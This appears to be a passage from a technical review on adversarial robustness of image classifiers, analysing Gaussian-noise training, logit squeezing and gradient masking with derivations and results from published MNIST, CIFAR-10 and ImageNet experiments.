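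Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had already tested squeezing with noise against much stronger attacks. They were checking claims by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), whose *Adversarial Logit Pairing* proposed training networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks, tuned PGD's step size and number of steps, and then repeated the attack from up to 10,000 random starting points on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

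| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Default PGD | Tuned PGD | Tuned PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing and noise | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, squeezing and noise | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The perturbation limits were ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255, twice the usual value, for CIFAR-10. Plots of the loss around an image showed many local peaks where a gradient-based attack can get stuck, which explains why restarting the attack made such a difference.

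Mosbach and colleagues did not test the networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained, but the two groups used similar settings on MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues also trained a network with the values that Mosbach and colleagues report, a squeezing strength of 0.5 and noise of 0.5. It scored 72.44% under 40-step PGD, close to the 70.6% in the table, and would probably not hold up much better than the earlier network under thousands of restarts. The CIFAR-10 claim is harder to judge because Shafahi and colleagues used a larger network, a stronger penalty, more noise and half the perturbation size. They also increased steps and restarts separately, while the attack that defeated squeezing in the earlier study increased both together and used a larger step size.

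Even a good standard test can miss this kind of masking. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of an existing classifier and trained only the added network, very briefly. They then combined three such models into a system that picked one at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, the system's accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack, one designed for that system. The added network had none of the usual causes of masking, such as image compression or vanishing gradients. Claims that lower confidence brings robustness therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks, and most of the claims for smoothing and squeezing have not been.

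### Other explanations

If overconfidence is not the main cause, something else must explain why small changes have such large effects. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity. In a linear classifier with $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction changes the output by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

In a linear classifier with 784 input pixels and an average weight of 0.1, changing each pixel by a tenth of its range (ε = 0.1) can change the output by 7.8. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so much the same can happen in them. The success of the linear estimate on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation for small perturbations. The explanation does not involve confidence, since multiplying every weight of a linear classifier by ten makes it far more confident but leaves its decision boundary in place.

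The formula also suggests that vulnerability should grow with the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved in 2018 that, at the start of training, the sum of the absolute gradients in many standard architectures grows with the square root of the input dimension. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested the effect of dimension on 192 networks, using three image datasets, each at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. At higher resolutions, attacks needed a smaller mean squared change per pixel value to succeed on 90% of images.

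The effect of resolution on the attack depends on how the change to the image is measured. For an undefended classifier based on the image model CLIP, the mean squared change on pictures of seeds fell about tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. The total L2 distance roughly doubled, because the larger image has 39 times as many values. The study also undermines a popular explanation based on theorems that show adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class is spread widely over the space of possible images. The real classes occupied a share of that space that shrank rapidly as resolution rose. The study leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the networks.

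Cubuk and colleagues argued that high dimension is not responsible, because their power law held across datasets of very different sizes. The two findings can both be right, because a shared exponent means errors grow with ε in the same way everywhere, but the constant $A$, which sets how many errors there are, can still depend on dimension.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial vulnerability comes from the way networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting features share directions, which is called superposition. Features that share directions interfere with one another. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their effects add up.

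Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Adversarial training lowered both. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They estimated superposition indirectly, from how well another network could reconstruct ResNet18's internal signals from a few features at a time. Reconstruction was better for the more robust versions, as the hypothesis predicts. Gorton and Lewis consider superposition at least one cause of vulnerability and possibly the main one, but they don't claim to have ruled out others. Attacks also succeeded on the small networks without confidence playing any role, since those networks reconstruct numbers and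 have no classes or softmax.

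## What Gaussian noise in training does to a classifier

Adversarial attacks succeed because small changes to an input can change the logits a lot. One defense that takes little computation is to train the classifier on slightly altered inputs, made by adding a random number to every pixel and keeping the label. Zantedeschi and colleagues gave two reasons for using Gaussian noise. Random noise produces training examples in many directions around each image, and they expected Gaussian noise to make the network's confidence fall gradually with distance from the training images.

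### The training objective and its expansion

Gaussian-noise training averages the loss $L(x, y)$ over the noise as well as over the training examples:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of network parameters, and $\delta$ is a vector of independent random numbers, one for each input value, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. The inner average has no simple formula for a deep network, so training estimates it from samples. Zantedeschi and colleagues made ten noisy copies of each image. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem, 2019) points out that inputs with many values may need many copies. It adds that strong noise can reduce clean accuracy, because the network has to give the same label to an image and a heavily corrupted version of it.

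If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion around the clean input approximates the loss:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\delta_i\delta_j\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The first sum averages to zero because each $\delta_i$ is positive as often as negative. In the second sum, products of two different values also average to zero, while each $\delta_i^2$ averages $\sigma^2$. This leaves the formula that *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) gives for any smooth loss:

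$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\, L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

Training with small noise therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the curvature of the loss. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this means for squared error. With outputs $y_k$ and targets $t_k$, the penalty is

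$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{k,i}\left[\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (y_k-t_k)\,\frac{\partial^2 y_k}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

The squared gradient can't be negative. The other part can have either sign, but Bishop showed that it drops out at the minimum, because the best output for a given input is the average of its targets, apart from a correction of order $\sigma^2$, so $y_k - t_k$ averages to almost zero. The remaining penalty discourages outputs that change steeply with the input, which is what a defence against small perturbations has to do. The argument assumes small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach the average target.

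### The penalty for a confident classifier

For a classifier with softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again gives the matrix $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, with $p_k(1-p_k)$ on the diagonal and $-p_k p_l$ elsewhere. Let $G$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients $\nabla_x z_k$. The chain rule then gives

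$$\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2} = \text{Tr}\bigl(G^\top(\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top)\,G\bigr) + \sum_k (p_k-t_k)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 z_k}{\partial x_i^2}$$

A ReLU network's logits are linear within each region of the input space, so their second derivatives are zero except at the borders between regions. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) makes the same observation about a related penalty, and uses a smoother unit to keep the curvature term active. Without that term, the noise penalty becomes

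$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{Tr}\bigl(G^\top(\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top)\,G\bigr) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k p_k\,\lVert\nabla_x z_k-\bar g\rVert_2^2, \qquad \bar g=\sum_k p_k\nabla_x z_k$$

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive the trace form for networks with noise in every layer. With two classes and a lead $m$ of one logit over the other, it reduces to

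$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla_x m\rVert_2^2$$

The correct label doesn't appear, but the confidence does. The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks rapidly as the network becomes more certain.

| Lead $m$ | Confidence | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

The penalty on a given gradient is more than 5,000 times smaller at a lead of 10 than at the decision boundary. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by enlarging its logits. Multiplying them by five raises a lead of 2 to 10 and multiplies the squared gradient by 25, but $p(1-p)$ shrinks so much that the penalty still falls about 90-fold. Very small noise therefore does little to stop logits from growing in a network that already classifies its training data confidently.

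### When the expansion fails

The approximation breaks down once the noise can change the logits by more than about 1. For example, a linear two-class classifier with a lead $m$ of 10 and a gradient $\nabla_x m$ of length 50 has a loss of 0.000045 on the clean input, which is 0.2 from the decision boundary.

| σ | Typical change in the lead | Average loss by the expansion | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
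| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.000051 | 0.000051 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.00019 | 0.00096 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.00061 | 0.062 |

At σ = 0.1 the expansion underestimates the average loss by a factor of 100, because about 2.3% of the noisy copies cross the boundary, where the loss is far larger, and the derivatives at the clean input don't reflect this. Noise at this level also removes the incentive to enlarge the logits. Multiplying them by five raises the actual average loss from 0.062 to about 0.22, because copies on the wrong side of the boundary incur a larger loss. Like the conflicting labels described earlier, these copies make the average loss lowest at a finite logit size.

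Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, found an exact version of this limit for one kind of network. It has a single hidden layer of S-shaped units and a linear output. Averaging its response over Gaussian noise has the same effect as replacing each unit's weight vector $w$ with

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert_2^2}}$$

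The new vector is never longer than $1/\sigma$, so with σ = 0.1 no unit's average response can be steeper than that of a unit with a weight vector of length 10.

In ReLU networks, the expansion can also fail because noise moves inputs across the boundaries between linear regions. A unit with input −0.01 is off and has a gradient of zero, so the expansion predicts that noise has no effect on it, but noise with σ = 0.1 added to that input would switch the unit on 46% of the time.

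Camuto and colleagues tested how much the expansion leaves out. In six-layer networks with noise in every layer, the penalty outweighed all the higher-order terms at the start of training and over the first 100 steps. On SVHN, networks trained with the penalty instead of noise had test losses similar to those of noise-trained networks throughout training. Those networks used smooth units and a noise variance of 0.1. The approximation can evidently work when the noise is not tiny, although the linear example shows that it may fail for a network with large logits and steep gradients.

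### Where noise lowers confidence

Zantedeschi and colleagues' claim about confidence can be checked against the lowest possible loss in a simple case. Suppose two classes are equally common, with every example of one at +1 and every example of the other at −1. Adding noise turns each class into a bell curve. The loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities at each point $x$ match the shares of the two classes among the noisy inputs there. The logarithm of the ratio between the two curves gives the ideal log-odds:

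$$\log\frac{p_{+}}{p_{-}} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2x}{\sigma^2}$$

| $x$ | Log-odds, σ = 0.3 | Confidence, σ = 0.3 | Confidence, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 0.99999 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 1.000 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Confidence falls towards the midpoint between the classes but keeps rising on the far side of each class. At σ = 0.3, the point $x = 3$ is almost seven standard deviations from the nearest training example, so noisy copies practically never reach it. But any copy that did would almost certainly come from the class at +1, so the ideal classifier is nearly certain there. Stronger noise widens the region where the classifier is uncertain but doesn't change this pattern. At σ = 1, it also puts 16% of the copies on the wrong side of the boundary.

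Zantedeschi and colleagues wrote that they wanted $p(y \mid x)$ to follow a Gaussian centred on the training input. But the Gaussian describes how often noisy copies land at a given point, which is part of $p(x)$, and a softmax classifier estimates only which class a copy at that point came from.

The region between two training images where the classifier is unsure can be very thin. If the images belong to different classes and are a distance $D$ apart, the ideal log-odds at a distance $s$ from their midpoint, along the line joining them, are $Ds/\sigma^2$. With $D = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, confidence already reaches 0.90 at a distance of 0.02 from the midpoint.

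Reed and colleagues analysed the opposite case, in which training inputs cover the whole space. Noise then replaces the target at each point with an average of the targets around it, which turns a sharp step between classes into a smooth curve. With σ = 0.3, the ideal confidence is 0.63 at a distance of 0.1 from the original step and 0.9996 at a distance of 1. As before, confidence is lowest at the boundary and rises with distance from it.

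Zantedeschi and colleagues were right that the shape of the noise matters. If the examples at +1 and −1 received uniform noise of up to 1.5 instead of Gaussian noise, the ideal confidence would be exactly 0.5 between −0.5 and 0.5 and jump to 1 outside that interval, rather than changing gradually. In their experiments with two-dimensional toy data, a small ReLU network trained on Gaussian noise also had smoother confidence than networks trained on adversarial examples or uniform noise. But they clipped the noisy points to the range of permitted inputs, so the training data did not constrain the network outside that range. The theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to ReLU networks regardless of their training data, so confidence still approaches 1 far from the data in almost every direction.

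Noise may still improve calibration on ordinary inputs. Camuto and colleagues report better calibration in networks with noise in every layer. In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) cite several studies in which other kinds of training noise reduced overconfidence, though they caution that accuracy and calibration are often at odds.

### Why noise rarely crosses a nearby boundary

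Gaussian noise does explore many directions, but it moves only a short way in each. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of

$$0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.5$$

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each input value also has a standard deviation of 0.1 along any one direction chosen in advance. If the nearest decision boundary is flat and 0.5 away, the noise crosses it only when its component toward the boundary exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. An attacker who knows the direction needs a perturbation of length 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, this changes each value by 0.009, or 2.3/255, well within the usual limit of 8/255.

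Training on 50,000 images 200 times each, with fresh noise every time, uses ten million noisy copies. If every image were 0.5 away from a flat boundary, only about three copies would cross it. Copies that come close without crossing also raise the loss, but they are rare too.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that, for a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the prediction. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. An attacker who is confined to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, but can choose the worst direction within it, needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest one. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, this factor is about 10.

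Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a bound on how rarely noise finds such a boundary. They assume that the boundary is flat near the image, at a distance $\varepsilon$, and that the noise is uniform within a ball of radius $\delta \ge \varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions. The probability that it changes the predicted class is then at most

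$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 5.54$ and $n = 3072$, the bound is about 2 in a million. If both distances stay fixed, the bound shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Sutton and colleagues extend the result to curved boundaries that don't bend too sharply, and to randomly drawn images instead of a single fixed image.

Their experiments compared adversarial and random perturbations on two-class networks. For every test image on which an attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the size of the smallest successful attack. The table gives the median share of these images that the network misclassified after at least one of the random perturbations.

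| Radius, relative to the attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

Random noise is much less effective than an attack of the same size. For two ImageNet networks, random noise drawn from a ball ten times as large as the attack fooled the network on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images.

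The CIFAR-10 result is nevertheless far higher than a flat boundary would allow. At ten times the attack's size, the bound is about 1 in 10 million per draw, so 2,000 draws should fool the network on at most about 0.02% of images. Either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attack missed closer errors. The second explanation would not require a very poor attack. If the true boundary were at half the distance the attack found, about 3 draws in 1,000 would cross it, and 2,000 draws would almost always include at least one that did.

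Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the effect disappears. If two classes fill the two halves of a ball with no gap between them, then in high dimensions most of the data lie extremely close to the boundary, so noise causes errors at a rate that does not shrink to zero as the dimension grows. They conclude that random testing misses adversarial examples when there is a gap between the classes. They consider noise an inefficient way to find or remove these examples, and their own test of training with noise supported this view. They extend it to defences that add noise at prediction time, such as randomized smoothing.

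### Noise errors as a sign of adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same geometry to argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are one phenomenon. Suppose a flat boundary lies at a distance $d$ from an image. Noise crosses it when the component in that direction exceeds $d$, so the error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

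$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

An error rate of 1% gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 from the image. A classifier that classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly still has an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy. Making noise errors much rarer moves the boundary only slightly farther from the image.

| Error rate in noise, σ = 0.1 | Distance to the boundary |
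|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Real decision boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. The networks had been trained normally, with noise of σ up to 0.4 or, for CIFAR-10 only, adversarially. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network could withstand, but noise training had more effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training had more effect on distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, because its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicts from its noise tolerance.

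For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time. Assuming a flat boundary, the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. Despite this nearby error, the network had 99.9995% confidence in the correct class on the clean image. At the error PGD found, it gave a wrong class 61.4% confidence, which rose to 99% after a further step of 0.07 in the same direction.

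A second argument holds for a boundary of any shape. If noise around an image causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a *noisy copy* to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and any other shape with the same error rate gives a smaller median distance. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances with 1,000 noisy copies per image and found all five networks close to the limit. Making the networks much more robust around noisy images would therefore require lowering their error rate in noise.

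The inequality does not apply to the clean image. A classifier could in principle be right everywhere within 5.54 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ = 0.1, it would misclassify about half of the noisy copies, but the clean image would have no adversarial example closer than 5.54. For clean images, the argument depends on the finding that real boundaries are roughly flat at the relevant scale.

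Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels and tested each one at the level it was trained on. Training on noise did not come close to eliminating errors on noisy images.

| σ | Training accuracy in noise | Test accuracy in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

The networks learned to classify noisy versions of their training images almost perfectly, but not noisy versions of new images. At σ = 0.15, the average error rate was 22.5%. For an image with exactly that error rate, the inequality implies that the typical noisy copy is within 0.11 of an error. On ImageNet, training with noise at σ = 0.4 gave 65.2% accuracy on noisy test images and reduced accuracy on clean ones from 75.9% to 74.2%.

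If adversarial examples and noise errors have a common cause, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that it did, although noise training improved adversarial robustness less than adversarial training did. They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of image corruptions.

| Training | All corruptions | Speckle noise | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
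| Ordinary | 76.3% | 62.8% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 81.8% | 77.0% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.1% | 58.9% |
| Noise, σ = 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 41.5% |

Both methods helped against noise but hurt when the contrast was low, so neither makes a classifier robust in general. Even against noise, the benefit can be fragile. An ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise classified 57% of very noisy images correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression, although the compressed images look almost the same.

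Ford and colleagues propose performance in noise as a check on new defences. Several defences that other researchers had already shown to rely on gradient masking did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a network can fail this check and still resist some attacks. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small L-infinity perturbations, yet its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small perturbations but not large ones.

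### How far the two views agree

The two groups disagree less about geometry than their conclusions suggest. Sutton and colleagues keep the total length of the noise fixed as the number of dimensions grows, which makes its component in any one direction shrink. Ford and colleagues fix the noise per pixel. The radius $\delta$ is then about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, and for large $n$ the bound from Sutton and colleagues approaches

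$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The dimension has disappeared from the formula, just as it is absent from the one Ford and colleagues use.

For a CIFAR-10 image, noise ten times as long as the smallest attack has a standard deviation in any one direction of less than a fifth of the distance to the boundary. Noise must be about 24 times as long as the attack to cross a flat boundary 1% of the time for CIFAR-10, and about 167 times as long for ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. A test needs enough noise to reveal how close the boundary is, because weaker noise causes almost no errors.

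They differ more over the value of noise training. Ford and colleagues think robustness to noise and robustness to attacks should be pursued together, while Sutton and colleagues argue that removing adversarial examples takes adversarial training. The flat-boundary formula implies that noise training can achieve only modest gains. With σ = 0.1, reducing the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.31. In practice, noise-trained networks still misclassify many new noisy images.

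### How unusual worst-case attacks are

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) studies the cases between random noise and a deliberate attack. It first compares standard attacks with a random search, which tries up to 700,000 perturbations of the same size on each image and succeeds if any one of them causes an error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the random search fooled a ResNet-50 on far fewer images than the attacks did, except at large perturbation sizes.

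Rossolini then tilted the noise towards the direction $v$ that an attack had found. He drew each perturbation from a normal distribution with mean $\kappa v$ and rescaled it to the length of the attack. At $\kappa = 0$ this is ordinary random noise, and as $\kappa$ grows the perturbation approaches the attack. He used $\kappa = D^{1/4}$ as a reference point, where $D$ is the number of input values. For ImageNet this is about 20, and the perturbation's component along $v$ is then roughly 5% of its length. The table gives his results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L2 limit of 2.

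| Attack | Attack success rate | Errors from noise tilted with $\kappa \approx 20$ | $\kappa$ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 6.9% | 56 |
| FGSM | 88.3% | 20.0% | 25 |
| Rossolini's noise-based attack | 97.3% | 26.6% | 19 |

PGD fools the network on every image, but often in a direction where few neighbouring perturbations also cause errors. FGSM succeeds less often, but its directions tend to lead to broader regions of error, which noise is more likely to reach. If noise training mainly removes these broad regions, testing with FGSM alone would make the training look more protective than it is.

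Confidence on the clean image was related to the risk from noise but not from a determined attacker. With little tilt ($\kappa = 5$), the images most at risk were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence, and confident predictions were largely stable. At $\kappa = 50$ and above, many confidently classified images failed too, and this happened more with ResNet-50 than with a Vision Transformer.

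## What experiments with Gaussian-noise training found

Experiments with noise training have produced seemingly contradictory results. Two groups trained CIFAR-10 networks with noise of nearly the same strength. One found that accuracy under attack rose by eight percentage points, while the other's figures imply a fall of four. The experiments also used different attacks, ranging from images built against another network to searches that followed the defended network's own gradients. Unless stated otherwise, the networks below received noise only during training.

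### MNIST digits under FGSM

Zantedeschi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ten noisy copies of each digit, at σ = 0.3. They attacked it with a version of FGSM that increases the step until the prediction changes. The network classified 73.96% of the attacked digits correctly, compared with 52.07% when trained without noise. The average change the attack needed, relative to the size of the image, rose from 0.202 to 0.440.

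The accuracy figures show that the attack was weak. A search that continues until the prediction changes should leave almost no correct answers, but this one failed on about half the digits even when the network had no defence. It searches in only one direction from each image, so it misses errors in other directions. Some of the 22-point gain may therefore come from the attack missing errors that a better search would have found.

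Training with noise also made the loss less steep around the test images, reducing the average length of its gradient from 0.0609 to 0.0244, while label smoothing raised it to 0.2289. But the loss gradient also depends on confidence, which smoothing lowers, so we can't tell from these figures how much the noise flattened the logits.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a much wider range of noise in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Training Data Perturbations*. They trained two networks, LeNet-5 and an eight-layer version of AlexNet, on 24 noisy versions of MNIST, each combining the 60,000 clean digits with 20,000 noisy ones. Within a version, every noisy digit was the same L2 distance from its original, and this distance ranged from 0.5 to 12 across versions. A distance of 12 corresponds to a σ of about 0.43. The test set contained 240,000 FGSM images, 10,000 at each of the 24 distances.

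Neither network ever classified more than 40% of the FGSM images correctly. AlexNet's clean accuracy stayed close to 100% at every noise level, and its accuracy on noisy digits rose from below 90% to nearly 100%. LeNet often failed to fit its training data because Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the training settings fixed as they changed the noise. This made its clean accuracy fluctuate, so its scores are poor evidence about the effect of noise.

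For AlexNet, accuracy on FGSM images rose consistently with the noise level, with a rank correlation of at least 0.8. The rise was small, but rank correlation measures how consistent a trend is, regardless of its size. Wang and colleagues saw a similar trend when they mislabeled up to half of the training digits and added no noise to the images. Accuracy stayed below 40% in both cases.

The 40% ceiling is for an average over all the attack sizes, so a network can score this low and still resist small attacks well. A network that resisted every attack up to a distance of 3.5 and none beyond it would score 29%, and one that resisted attacks up to 4.5 would score 37.5%. For comparison, the usual MNIST limit of ε = 0.3 allows a distance of 8.4. The same AlexNet design scored above 80% after training on FGSM images at distances between 4 and 10.5, but the test used the same kind of attack, which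 favours FGSM training.

Wang and colleagues describe the FGSM images as one fixed test set. If they built those images from the gradients of an ordinary network, the test was a transfer attack on the noise-trained networks, and a white-box attack could have lowered the scores further. Shafahi and colleagues' noise-trained MNIST network had only 11.24% accuracy under white-box PGD.

### Attacks transferred from another network

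Zantedeschi and colleagues also tested their noise-trained network on images made to attack a different network, which had a residual connection and no defence. For CIFAR-10 they lowered σ to 0.05. The table gives accuracy on the attacked images.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, noise | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 94.46% | 98.47% | 51.55% | 59.96% |
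| Random step, then FGSM | 40.70% | 80.25% | 57.22% | 71.93% |
| DeepFool | 92.95% | 97.84% | 77.76% | 76.80% |
| JSMA | 97.95% | 98.96% | 76.85% | 76.45% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.10% | 97.87% | 77.79% | 76.61% |

JSMA, the Jacobian saliency map attack, repeatedly changes the pixel with the largest effect on the output until the network predicts the attacker's chosen class.

On MNIST, training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy against every attack tested. The largest gain was against FGSM with a random first step, where accuracy nearly doubled. But rounding each pixel to black or white raised accuracy against that attack to 91.09%, more than noise training did. MNIST digits are already almost pure black and white, so rounding removes many small perturbations and hardly affects the digit. Ordinary photographs are not like this, so gains on MNIST are weak evidence about them.

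On CIFAR-10, training with noise helped only against the two versions of FGSM. Under the other three attacks, the noise-trained network was 0.4 to 1.2 points less accurate than the undefended one. All three attacks make small changes, just large enough to fool the network they target, and such changes often fail on another network. The undefended network's accuracy was almost the same under all three, between 76.85% and 77.79%, which suggests that the attacks barely affected it. If so, the small losses probably reflect slightly lower clean accuracy, and these results are weak evidence about robustness.

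Zantedeschi and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently made the CIFAR-10 model more robust than other defences did. The table is consistent with this, since the other defences did worse than theirs under these three attacks. For example, a network trained adversarially with FGSM had 71.17% accuracy under DeepFool. But an undefended network did better than any of the defended ones in these tests.

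None of these attacks was designed to defeat noise training, and the FGSM perturbation of 0.1 is about three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. A transfer attack with a large perturbation mostly tests whether the network still classifies images correctly after changes designed to fool a different network.

### White-box attacks on CIFAR-10

A direct test with PGD gives a much lower figure. As part of a larger comparison in *Self-Progressing Robust Training*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 and attacked it using PGD at ε = 0.03, close to the usual 8/255.

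| Training | Robust accuracy, 20 steps | Robust accuracy, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.44% | 9.46% |
| Adversarial | 36.63% | 36.29% |

Noise training helped, but the attack still fooled the network on about nine images in ten. Under the longer attack, the noise-trained network also lost about a quarter of its 20-step robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained network lost almost none. A stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, would probably lower the noise-trained network's robust accuracy further.

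Cheng and colleagues obtained much higher figures by combining noise with other changes to the training data. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, gave 0.08% robust accuracy by itself against a 100-step attack, but 40.29% when combined with noise. Noise with a learned form of label smoothing reached 53.79%. These combinations resemble noise with logit squeezing, which failed against Mosbach and colleagues' stronger attacks. The full method, which combines noise, mixup and learned label smoothing, kept about 58% robust accuracy against an attack with ten restarts, but that test was much milder than Mosbach and colleagues'.

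Two studies from 2026 report larger gains from noise, but their networks also added it to each input at prediction time. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) raised an EfficientNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L-infinity attack at ε = 0.03 from 0.2% to 25.5%. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 74.5% to 68.5%. When the attack averaged its gradients over many draws of the noise, accuracy under attack was 12.0%. Adding a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but keeps its edges, raised accuracy under the averaged attack to 18.9%.

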